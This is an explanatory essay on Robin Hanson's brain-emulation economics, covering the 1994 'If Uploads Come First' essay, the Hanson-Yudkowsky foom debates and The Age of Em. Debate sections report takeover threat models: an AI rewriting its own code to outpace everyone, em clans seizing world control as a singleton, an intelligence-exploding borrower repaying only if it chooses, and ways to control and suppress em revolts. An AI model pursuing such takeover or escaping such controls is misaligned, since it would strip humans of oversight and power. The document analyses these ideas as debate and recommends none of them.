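# Ems: Robin Hanson's brain emulations and the society he predicted for them

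## What an em is, and the 1994 essay behind the idea

An em is a software copy of a particular human brain, faithful enough to think, talk and work as the original person would. The word is short for "brain emulation". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, uses it for a hypothetical kind of worker. Scanning one skilled person would produce a program that could fill as many jobs as there are computers to run it. No one has built an em, but Hanson asks what would happen to wages, population and human values if someone did.

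The idea of running a mind on a computer predates Hanson's interest in it. In a 1956 novel, Arthur C. Clarke described a city that stored its inhabitants' minds in a central computer, and in 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on how to map a brain's wiring. Economists had not studied the subject. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) credit Hanson's 1994 essay with the first examination of how copyable minds would affect an economy.

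### Copying a brain without understanding it

In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) defines an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain. Only the signals have to match, so the device can run on computer chips and need not resemble living tissue. Because it mimics a particular person's brain, the em starts out with that person's skills, memories and temperament. In a talk of the same name, Hanson said that people would have to convince a new em that it was the emulation, since its last memory would be of being the human.

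Building an em requires three technologies, none of them good enough yet. The first is cheap, fast, highly parallel computers to run the model. The second is scanners that can record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, including each cell's type and connections. The third is a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals on. Hanson guesses that all three will be ready within roughly a century. The first emulations of simple animals such as fruit flies could arrive within years, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

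Hanson argues that engineers could copy the brain even if scientists cannot explain it, and he compares the task to keeping old software running. Suppose a company depends on a program written for a machine that nobody makes any more. Its engineers could study the program, guess how it works and write a new one. Or they could write an emulator, a layer of software that makes a new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. To write the emulator, they need to understand the old machine well, but they don't need to understand the program. In the brain's case, the cells are the machine. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it is enough to know how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why the whole arrangement works.

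Sandberg and Bostrom call this a hypothesis, which seems right. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal chain of causes down to some level of detail. Nobody knows what level a brain requires. Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model of small brain units must exist, because physics is local and finite and because brain states survive small disturbances, but he allowed that finding it might be hard. An emulation that was slightly wrong, for example in the hormonal control of emotion, would probably go mad. The software comparison is a decent argument that copying a brain needs no theory of intelligence, but it leaves open how detailed the cell models must be, and the date of the first em depends heavily on that.

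An em's owner could start, stop, copy or erase it, or change its speed, but would not understand the program well enough to splice one person's musical talent into another person's memories. Hanson's working assumption is that no one can redesign an em's mind, apart from a limited set of tweaks. Ems would therefore keep human motives, and economists could analyze them with the tools they already use for people.

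Several neighboring words cover parts of this ground:

- "Upload" is the older word, and the one Hanson used in 1994. It suggests that a person has moved into a computer, and so invites the question of whether the program is really you.
- "Whole brain emulation", or WBE, puts the stress on the technique: the scan, the cell models, the hardware. It also serves as a name for the model that results.
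- "Em", which Hanson took up later, puts the stress on a worker and member of society, someone who earns wages and pays rent.
- "De novo AI" is the contrasting term, for AI that people build or train without copying a particular brain. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, trace it to a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon and explicitly leave whole brain emulation out of it. A language model trained on human writing is de novo AI in this sense, however human it sounds, because nobody scanned a brain to make it.

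### The argument of "If Uploads Come First"

Hanson (1994) began *If Uploads Come First* by arguing that if designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design problems people will ever face, computers might match the brain's raw power well before anyone could program them to match its abilities. Copying an existing brain could then achieve those abilities sooner. He offered this as an impression from nine years of AI research and conceded that many researchers disagreed.

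The rest of the essay depends on that premise, mainly because human labor stays valuable, however good the tools become, as long as no one has human-level AI. Investors can then make a great deal of money from software that supplies that labor. Uploads would at first suit trades that need only crude hands and eyes, such as mathematics or writing novels. Better robot bodies and virtual reality would open most other trades to them.

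Uploads can also be copied. A copy of a trained adult can start work at once, whereas a child needs about two decades of care and schooling before it earns anything. The upload population could therefore grow as fast as factories make the hardware and lenders finance it. Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her. Someone offers to finance a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start from scratch, perhaps in debt for its hardware. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living.

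Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract lawyer earns $100,000 a year. The hardware for one more copy costs $15,000 a year, including loan repayments, and everything else the copy needs for a tolerable life costs $5,000. The copy earns $80,000 more than it costs, so lender and lawyer both want to make it, and then to make another. As copies compete for the same contracts, the wage falls, say to $60,000. Some uploaded lawyers now decide that they would not wish such a life on a copy, and stop making them. This changes very little as long as a few others continue, because each new copy still earns $40,000 more than it costs. Copying stops being profitable only as the wage nears $20,000.

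By then, a human lawyer who needs $40,000 for food and rent has left the profession. More lawyers are working than before, and a large fraction of them may be copies of one woman. "A few" people willing to copy themselves means just enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages up.

Hanson named several factors that would slow the fall in wages or stop it at a slightly higher level, though none removes the incentive to make copies while other families are free to do so. Employers take time to absorb new workers, and people learn most jobs by working beside those who already do them. Many near-identical minds may do badly where originality matters. Janitors should be safe for longer than programmers because their work requires a body. A family of copies that had paid for expensive training might also limit its own numbers to recover the cost, much as a software firm charges more than the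 cost of one extra download.

Little of this depends on brains. Any worker that a factory can make cheaply, and that can do what people do, pulls wages toward the cost of making it, and Hanson says the same of robots in general. An em differs in that it has to consent, or at least has human feelings about its situation.

### Lower wages and more wealth

Hanson claimed that total wealth would rise while wages fell. That can sound like a trick, but it follows from a textbook model that he sketched in a footnote, in which output is a product of powers of labor and capital:

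Y = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here Y is output, L is the amount of labor, K is capital (machines, buildings, land) and a is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker, which is aY/L. For example, if a is two thirds, capital is fixed and copying multiplies labor by 125, output rises 25-fold, since 125 to the power two thirds is 25. The wage falls to a fifth, so a worker who earned $100,000 would earn $20,000. Capital owners' income also rises 25-fold.

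Under those assumptions, a person who once earned $100,000 in wages and $50,000 from investments could lose the job and live on $1,250,000 a year. A person who had only the wages would have no income. The model leaves out a lot, most importantly how ownership is divided, but it shows why Hanson wrote that uploads *could* make almost everyone better off. Whether they would depends on who owns the investments when copying becomes cheap.

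Hanson therefore advised people to diversify while their labor still had market value. They should buy mutual funds and real estate, and find ways to trade a share of their future wages for other assets or, failing that, save more. He added in a footnote that the same strategy suits a world where AI arrives before uploads.

Hanson recommended that governments, if voters insisted on action, tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to the people who lost out. He argued that a ban in one country would only move the technology to another, and that delay would make things worse because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads would then be cheaper to copy and run faster, the change would be more sudden, and a handful of early copies could fill almost every job. He also warned against segregating uploads or treating them as property, arguing that people seldom revolt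 against a society in which they live, trade and have friends. This last argument rests on loose historical analogy and is much weaker than his argument about wages.

### Which minds multiply

One objection is that few people today who would make productive uploads would work for bare upkeep, so the copying should stop when the volunteers run out. Hanson replied that the volunteers' values would not stay typical for long.

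Among ordinary humans, selection for values that promote large families works slowly. Income per head has been rising for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, and the world has changed faster than inheritance could follow. Selection would work much faster among uploads, because a copy inherits the original's values almost perfectly and can be made as soon as there is hardware to run it. In the invented example above, some lawyers stop copying themselves once wages fall below $60,000, while a lawyer content with $20,000 continues. Before long most uploaded lawyers share her outlook, though no individual has changed their mind. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

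Hanson expected the survivors to be capable people who value life even when it is hard, but he did not expect them to be as poor as possible. Uploads who copied themselves wildly for company would multiply for a while, then lose out to those who invested better. Over the long run, selection would favor whatever earned a line of copies the highest return. It would remove luxuries but keep leisure that makes workers productive. It would also favor a relaxed view of death. Suppose a copy can take a gamble that will probably fail and leave it without money or hardware. An upload who regards this outcome as something like forgetting a drunken party will accept the gamble, and will leave more copies than one who regards it as dying and refuses.

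Hanson gave two sentences to whether uploads would feel anything. He argued that an upload must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original, and so many people will believe that it does. This is a reasonable forecast of what people will believe, and his wage argument doesn't depend on whether uploads feel, because an employer pays for the work. But it is no evidence that uploads do feel, and parts of the essay assume that they do. For example, the preference of a copy living in poverty to exist counts in favor of the scenario only if the copy can feel.

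### Could a law keep wages up?

The essay came out in *Extropy*, a small transhumanist magazine, and economists took little notice. Hanson tried some formal modeling a few years later but dropped it on advice that it would hurt his career. The fullest published reply came from James Hughes, a bioethicist who called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He and Hanson debated the scenario by email in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007).

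Much of it concerns whether Hanson was forecasting the low wages or recommending them. He insisted that he was forecasting them, and explained that economists usually model a lightly regulated case before they add policies to it. Hughes objected that the supply of labor is only one of the things that set pay. Governments also pass minimum wage laws, cap working hours and tax the rich to support the poor. They could do the same for uploads and limit copying too. Hughes suggested a law reserving at least 30 percent of an upload's processing time for its own unpaid pursuits.

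In Hanson and Hughes, Hanson replied with an example in which running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1,000,000 a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every machine able to run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many people it must have taken to make each product. They would have to do this worldwide, because a single territory without the law would attract all the work. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times the unregulated level, or $10 a year in this example.

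Hughes agreed that a wage floor would need global enforcement, but unlike Hanson, he concluded that states should get better at enforcing laws. He thought cheaper surveillance would help, as automatic cameras help enforce speed limits. He seems to accept Hanson's economic argument that free copying drives pay down to the cost of upkeep. They disagree about whether a world government strong enough to prevent this is possible or desirable.

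Hanson and Hughes also disagree about whose interests count. A high minimum wage works by preventing most uploads from ever existing. Hughes thinks this harms no one, because possible people have no rights. Hanson thinks creating a life worth living is a good deed, so he counts the billions of lives never created as a reason against the law, though not a decisive one. The effect of redistribution also depends on how copies are counted. If each copy counts as a person, taxing uploads to support unemployed humans takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. If all the copies of one human count as a single party, the most copied may be the richest of all. When pressed on which of these groups he meant to help, Hughes said "rich to poor" would do. He later granted that whether to treat a family of copies as one rich individual or a vast number of poor ones was a serious problem that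 he could not yet solve.

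## The 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and how the word was adopted

Hughes had wanted a world government strong enough to prop up uploads' wages. Yudkowsky, Hanson's next opponent, thought a single research project might become a world government without anyone's consent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In late 2008, he and Hanson argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive and who would control it. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to rewrite its own code would use each improvement to find the next one, and might soon outdo everyone else put together. The debaters called this "foom". Hanson agreed that machines would one day speed up growth enormously, but he expected many firms and countries to share in that growth. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprinted the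 posts with a selection of the comments.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood better than anyone how computer tools could help make better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse contributes very little to designing a better mouse, and that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

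On 22 November Hanson turned to whole brain emulation, which he called the AI scenario he understood best. It made a useful test case because an emulation would start with the abilities of the person scanned, and an economist could reason about its cost and who would pay for it, whereas nobody knew what a self-improving AI would be able to do. Hanson wanted to know whether the first project to succeed would get so far ahead that everyone else's future depended on its goodwill.

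### From "bots" to "ems"

Hanson had no settled name for these minds. He had called them uploads in 1994 and robots in a magazine article of June 2008. That same month a blogger at Econlib (2008) described his view under the name "brain emulation", and objected that an emulator which had never lived in the blogger's body could not direct it to catch a baseball. (A faithful copy of a trained brain would presumably include the training.)

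The November post called the emulations "bots". In the comments, Hanson wrote that they would surely have some short name and asked, "If not 'bots,' how about 'ems'?" Yudkowsky answered "Let's go with 'ems'", and added in brackets that he did not see what was wrong with "uploads". The 2013 book shortens Hanson's comment and omits this question, which appears there only where Yudkowsky quotes it. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, was using "ems" by the next day, and Hanson used it in a post the day after that. Hanson probably coined the word in his comment, since no earlier use has come to light, but he may have tried it somewhere else first.

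### A lead of about a year

In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson argues that the exclusive right to make an em that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But nobody could raise a trillion dollars from investors for a project with a 1 percent chance of success, because too many clever-looking people make wild promises. Once a project with those odds cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative.

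Hanson guessed that the leader's rivals would then be little more than a year behind. He could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected most projects to take similar paths, and news of even a very expensive success to bring in enormous sums. The leader would use its head start to cut costs. Sales would begin when an em cost well below the wage in some profession, although regulators and customers might take months or years to accept it. The first group to make a working em might not be the first to sell one, and another group might be the first to make ems very cheap.

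The winner could earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But customers everywhere would use fast ems to develop better chips and ems. The whole economy would speed up, then settle into a faster rate of growth.

Hanson expected this mainly because know-how leaks to competitors. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, he argued, because other species could not copy what humans had learned. The first farmers gained a smaller advantage because their neighbors could take up farming too, and the first industrialists gained a smaller one still. Em projects would hire from the same pool of workers and buy from the same suppliers, so their know-how would leak as well.

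He had said only that no project could take over the world "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel". Shulman replied that copying is an easy way to build a cartel, which would be larger and more united than any before it. A project could scan a few skilled people who shared an ideology and run millions of copies of them. It could test their loyalty on spare copies and go back to a saved version whenever their values began to drift. A government that controlled much of the world's computing hardware could put such copies in charge of its weapons and surveillance.

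Hanson thought this was far-fetched. He said profit-seeking projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that anyone who has watched twins fight should doubt that copies would stay united. Shulman answered that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Hanson's remark about twins is fair for copies that lead separate lives for years, but it doesn't address Shulman's proposal to keep restoring them from a saved original.

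### Shulman's growth model

In a post of his own that day, Shulman described the leader's advantage with three quantities. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and ems have spent on improving em design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s, because research makes ems cheaper to run. The stock then grows at the rate

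ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is the number of em researchers at work, each of whom adds one researcher-year per year. Their discoveries raise e, so the same machines can run more researchers, who make more discoveries.

Shulman left the form of e(s) open, and everything depends on it. In the simplest case efficiency rises in proportion to research, so that e = ks for some constant k. The equation becomes ds/dt = hks, and its solution is exponential growth:

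s(t) = s₀ × exp(hkt)

Here s₀ is the stock at the start. The doubling time is 0.69/(hk). For example, if hk is 0.35 per year, research doubles every two years. Ten times the hardware makes hk 3.5 and cuts the doubling time to a tenth, or about ten weeks.

If e rises faster than s, growth outruns any exponential. With e = ks², the solution is

s(t) = s₀ / (1 − hks₀t)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(hks₀). A project that starts out growing at the same 35 percent a year gets there in just under three years, or in about three and a half months with ten times the hardware. No real quantity becomes infinite, of course. The result means that progress keeps accelerating until it meets some limit that the equation leaves out. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

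Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in h would turn steady growth into an immediate explosion, which is too strong. In this equation, the extra hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it never turns steady growth into runaway growth. The distinction might not matter to a rival that was a year's work behind a leader doubling every ten weeks.

Shulman argued that by the time an em engineer is cheaper than a human one, a few thousand human researchers will have been making good progress for years. A government could then give the project a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run many millions of em researchers. A private project could pay for hardware by selling music, games and books online through a front company, without revealing who made them. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and promise them vast rewards, or blackmail them. James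 Miller, an economist who also wrote a guest post, pointed out that a project could rent its computers. He roughly estimated that $300 million would pay for a thousand hours on hardware worth about $3 billion.

The model has a weakness, because Shulman's equation counts a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. Yudkowsky himself identified the problem in a later debate, while making a different point. He said that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers but much less than twice the progress. Ems that think faster would avoid part of this problem, since one mind could follow a long line of work to its end.

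Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude early on, because the first em would probably model the brain in more detail than it needed. He expected further savings to be much harder to find. In Shulman's equation, e(s) would rise steeply and then flatten, so the leader would get a burst of progress that soon slowed. Hanson and Shulman could agree on this and still disagree about whether anyone else would be close enough to share in the burst.

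### The price of an em researcher

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that a firm that makes ems cheaply earns a profit, but the money doesn't make it especially good at finding the next improvement, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would use ems to do the research, so whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

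The opportunity cost of using something is what you give up by not using it in some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader can run an em engineer for $10,000 a year and rent that engineer out for $100,000. Each engineer it keeps for its own research costs it $100,000 in lost rent, and a rival can hire one for the same price. The leader gets rich, but its research is no cheaper than anyone else's. Hanson added that if buying from yourself at wholesale prices were a great advantage, firms would merge to get it, but in practice most conglomerates would do better if they split up.

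Shulman replied that the leader would be foolish to rent its ems out, because legal protection for software is weak and wide sales would give the design away, ending a very profitable monopoly. Yudkowsky noted that many companies sell services and keep their source code private. Miller agreed with Hanson that a rival with a worse design but good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman said this would work only where lenders could count on the law to get their money back, and that a borrower that had gone through an intelligence explosion would repay them only if it chose to.

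Hanson's reply is right for a competitive market but weak for the period he and Shulman were arguing about. A sole supplier can't rent out another million engineers at $100,000 each, because the extra supply would push down the rent on all of them. It will stop adding engineers to the market when one more would raise its total income by no more than the $10,000 that engineer costs to run. After that, an extra engineer for its own laboratory costs it only $10,000, while a rival still pays the market rent. Competition would remove this advantage once several firms sold ems, but by then the others would already have caught up.

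### Would obsolete ems accept eviction?

Yudkowsky also objected that ems are not AI. He classed them as modified humans, "just people in silicon instead of carbon", who would think faster than other people but be hardly any better at redesigning a mind. He saw Hanson's scenario as "more of the same but faster". He also doubted that anyone could make ems a thousand times cheaper without understanding them well enough to make them smarter. If he was right, Hanson's assumption that ems would keep ordinary human minds would not hold for long.

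Ems with human feelings would also resent exploitation. Yudkowsky did not believe that biological humans could live off a far larger and faster population of ems for more than a week before the ems stopped them. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor exterminating the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past hundred years had involved robbing and killing an unusually prosperous minority. He added that even peaceful redistribution would be a disaster for humans, because an equal share would be less than a human body needs to live.

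The next day he worked this into a longer argument about what happens to ems whose skills go out of date. In his scenario, as in Hanson's 1994 essay, competition has driven wages down to the cost of upkeep, and most ems rent the hardware they run on. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in one of Google's server farms, all specializing in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent.

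These ems know that Google is about to delete them all, and most other ems expect the same to happen to them soon. Shulman asked why they would comply when they could use politics or violence to take what they needed from capital owners. In a conflict, numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more than legal title. The owners would therefore lose their wealth unless they could reliably make a whole clan, all the copies of one human, accept death. But if owners could control ems that well, Shulman argued, a government or firm could use an equally obedient population of ems to set up a singleton, a single power that controls the world.

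Hanson replied in a post called "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". Ordinary people in poor societies, he wrote, have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and few of those societies were totalitarian. Lenders might have to promise ems a minimum retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap and slow virtual reality. Cultures that managed without such promises would have an advantage over the rest. He listed several ways to prevent revolts:

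- fitting em bodies with a device that can find and disable them
- bringing in new versions slowly, and keeping copies that will become obsolete together on hardware far apart
- training each clan in several trades, so that it does not end when one of them does
- choosing ems who have never revolted, even in simulated tests
- making other copies of the same em the owners who pull the plug

He didn't know which would work best, he said, "but I'll bet something will."

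Shulman agreed that such methods could work and said that this had been his point, since Hanson's scenario depended on powerful means of control. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use these methods to take over the world. Hanson gave no probability. He answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice has produced a totalitarian regime.

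Hanson's historical examples are not very reassuring about the Alices, because millions of expert programmers, running on the machines in question, might do far more to save themselves than starving peasants or the frail elderly could. But the other half of Shulman's dilemma is weaker than he made it sound. Several of Hanson's methods work by keeping ems scattered and divided, which would be useless to anyone who wanted them to conquer the world together. Selecting for docile ems, however, would help a dictator as much as a landlord. In 2010 Shulman wrote *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper about groups of copies that act as one.

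### Winner-take-all technology and war

By this stage Hanson was telling Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asking whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller, a social scientist, said that he did.

Hanson set out his objection more calmly a week later, in "Total Tech Wars". He argued that people can describe any new technology as a race that one side must win, and that once enough of them believe it, they stop trading and sharing and start preparing to fight. Careless talk about a winner-take-all race could therefore help to start one. He saw no reason to describe ems in these terms. Nuclear weapons are good only for war, but firms would buy ems because they cost less than other workers.

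Hanson conceded that one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in modeling brain cells when computers were already very cheap. If the group also believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power.

Yudkowsky answered that beliefs matter only in some cases. If a technology improves smoothly, nobody can get far ahead, even in secret. If it improves somewhat faster, a leader can get far ahead unless people share what they know. Fear of a race can cause one only in this second case. If the technology improves in sudden, large jumps, someone will get the chance to take over regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. He put AI in this last group. Shulman was mostly worried about states. He said a country that could safely disarm all the others would be tempted to do it, and he wanted treaties backed by inspection.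 He thought governments would not allow uncontrolled private work on ems, just as they would not let citizens own nuclear missiles.

### The live debate of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again on 29 June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

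Most of the evening was about AI, but Hanson volunteered that his em scenario was closer to Yudkowsky's fears than his general view was. Unlike half-finished software, which is often useful, an emulation that is almost right does nothing. Once someone gets it right, it works as well as a person and can be copied at once. The danger depends on which of the three necessary technologies comes last. If computers are still expensive when scanning and cell modeling are ready, which Hanson thought most likely, ems will spread gradually as hardware gets cheaper. If scanning comes last, a large consortium will probably pay for the final step. The worst case is for cell modeling to come last, because nobody can predict when one team will solve it, and cheap computers will already be available.

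This is a retreat from the 2008 post, in which the leader was never much more than a year ahead. Although a year is a short lead in a market that takes years to accept a new product, it is a very long one for a team that can run millions of fast researchers on the day its model works.

Yudkowsky also made a concession. He cited what he remembered as Shulman's view, that whoever had ems 10 percent faster than everyone else's would soon own the whole market. Hanson replied that being 10 percent better at one thing, or even twice as good, is seldom a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky had just recalled a study of factories in which productivity varied fivefold and the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded Hanson's point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient."

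Hanson and Yudkowsky did not settle how well anyone can keep a secret. Hanson said that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and fail, while Yudkowsky named the National Security Agency as an organization that succeeds. In the comments on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a forum post that quotes Hanson's account of the evening, a reader added that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States. A four-year lead would be very long for ems.

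Before the debate, the audience favored Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, it favored Hanson's by 33 to 32. Hanson counted this as a win but didn't think it reflected much on him, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The margin moved by six votes, while the number of people taking a side fell by 20. When the moderator announced that many more people were now undecided, Hanson said, "Good. You should be undecided."

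## The world described in The Age of Em, and its critics

Hanson turned these arguments into a book, *The Age of Em*, which Oxford University Press published in 2016. Most of its 500 pages describe daily life among ems, including their jobs, cities, marriages and swearing. The revised paperback of June 2018 has four new sections and 18 percent more text.

As before, Hanson assumes that ems arrive well before human-level AI, that they are cheap to copy, and that people can make only small changes to their minds. He then works out what standard findings in physics, engineering, economics and sociology imply for such a world, usually assuming competitive markets and light regulation. When several outcomes look about equally likely, he picks the one that is easiest to analyze. This gives him a single "baseline" scenario, to which others can add variations.

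Hanson put the chance of this exact scenario at well below one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of the futures that meet his assumptions, and in at least 10 percent of all futures. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, quotes these odds in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and suggests looking for the smallest change to the assumptions that would radically change the outcome, which is roughly what the book's better critics did.

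Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote the first academic review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017). He welcomed the use of social science on a subject that engineers and philosophers had dominated. He called the book by far the most detailed account of an em world and recommended using it as an encyclopedia, but he found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson had cited a news article about the size of Amazon's data centers to support his claim that ems would gain by crowding into cities. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that economists understand quite well why cities form, and that an em world would have much less travel congestion, which is one of the main forces working against cities.

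Baum also suspected that Hanson had filled the em world with institutions he wanted for our own, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson answered that futurists always imagine better machines but forget to imagine better institutions, which a more competitive world would adopt. A Washington Monthly writer doubted this kind of reasoning in general, because real firms seem to copy one another for social and political reasons at least as often as they find the efficient solution. That is a fair objection to Hanson's forecasts of voting rules and auctions, but it matters less for his forecast of wages, which would fall as soon as a few people found it profitable to make copies of ems.

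### Wages, clans and spurs

The 1994 essay had explained why copying pushes wages toward the cost of upkeep, and in the book Hanson estimates how close they get. Once ems of about 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers find about 1,000 useful mind tweaks, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If those cost $5,000 a year, an em would earn at most about $20,000. Office work and manual work would pay the same. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, but they need not go hungry or fall ill, and virtual luxuries would cost little.

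Most of the pay goes to the 1,000 or so most productive clans. Each has a single name, such as "John", and its members are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. A clan lends its members money, takes legal responsibility for them, and advises them using the recorded experience of others in the same position. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a bar where the customers and the bartender are all Elon Musks, and the bartender knows what everyone drinks.

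Most of the ems' work is done by spurs. An em makes a spur, a copy of itself, at the start of a working day, and by the end of the day the spur has finished its task and either ended or retired. Hanson thinks this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the clan loses whatever the spur learned. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon who has just had a full night's sleep. The copy operates until it tires, and the hospital then deletes it and starts again from the saved version, so it never pays for another night's sleep. This works only if the surgeon doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next.

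Spurs can also keep secrets. Two ems who distrust each other can each put a spur into a sealed "safe", where the spurs talk freely. The safe releases only a yes or a no, and then both spurs end. This lets one em prove to another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know".

Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after at most a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire by slowing down, since an em's running cost is proportional to its speed. In Alexander's example, running at human speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 invested at 1 percent earns ten cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. An economy growing as fast as Hanson's would presumably pay much more than 1 percent. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, and in two calendar years this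 retiree would experience about 17.5 hours.

### Life at a thousand times human speed

A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed. It costs 1,000 times as much per hour as an em at human speed but no more per thought, which is why Hanson takes this to be the typical speed for work.

A signal traveling at the speed of light can cross 15 kilometers and return in 0.1 milliseconds. To a kilo-em this feels like 0.1 seconds, which is about as fast as a person can react. Two kilo-ems at opposite ends of a city can therefore talk in virtual reality without noticing a delay. Ems running ten times faster would have to be within 1.5 kilometers of each other. Physical travel is miserable for kilo-ems because a one-hour flight feels like six weeks.

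Slower ems have a different problem, which is that their jobs change during their careers. If the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em experiences one doubling in about 83 years and can spend a century-long career in much the same job. An em at 100 times human speed would live through 12 doublings in an equally long career. The whole era lasts one or two calendar years, which a kilo-em experiences as 1,000 to 2,000 years. Hanson rounds this up to "several millennia" in the book's *Introduction*.

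### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson's first reason for expecting such growth is how quickly factories can duplicate themselves. He estimates that a factory today needs one to three months to produce machines matching its own in quantity, quality and value. He also cites a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

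The economy doesn't grow that fast today because factories cannot make workers. In the formula from the 1994 essay, with labor's exponent at two thirds, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both labor and capital doubles it. Factories can make em hardware, so labor and capital can double together. Hanson says fast thinking adds little to this growth.

His second reason is historical. Growth sped up more than fiftyfold when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Hanson estimates that another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month, though he admits that this history is a weak basis for a forecast. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a jump of exactly fiftyfold would reduce the doubling time to about three and a half months. Reducing it to one month would require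 a 180-fold jump.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and close friend at George Mason, listed ten criticisms of the book on Econlib and called monthly doubling of the economy its "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out earlier jumps in growth. He said obstacles had delayed those jumps but not stopped them, and that a country that cleared its obstacles first might dominate the world. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and gave it odds of one in a million even if ems arrive.

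In a summary of his views posted on Econlib, Caplan said that the economy would never double in a year. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what piece of infrastructure could not double in a year, however good the technology. Ems need very little land, which is the obvious candidate. A doubling time of a month is harder to defend, because Hanson's factory figures leave out the time it takes to open mines and build power stations, which would also have to double.

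Wages would still fall if growth were slower, because they depend on how cheap copies are. Slower growth would mainly make the era last longer. If each doubling took a year, an era of 12 to 24 doublings would last 12 to 24 years, and humans would have time to respond.

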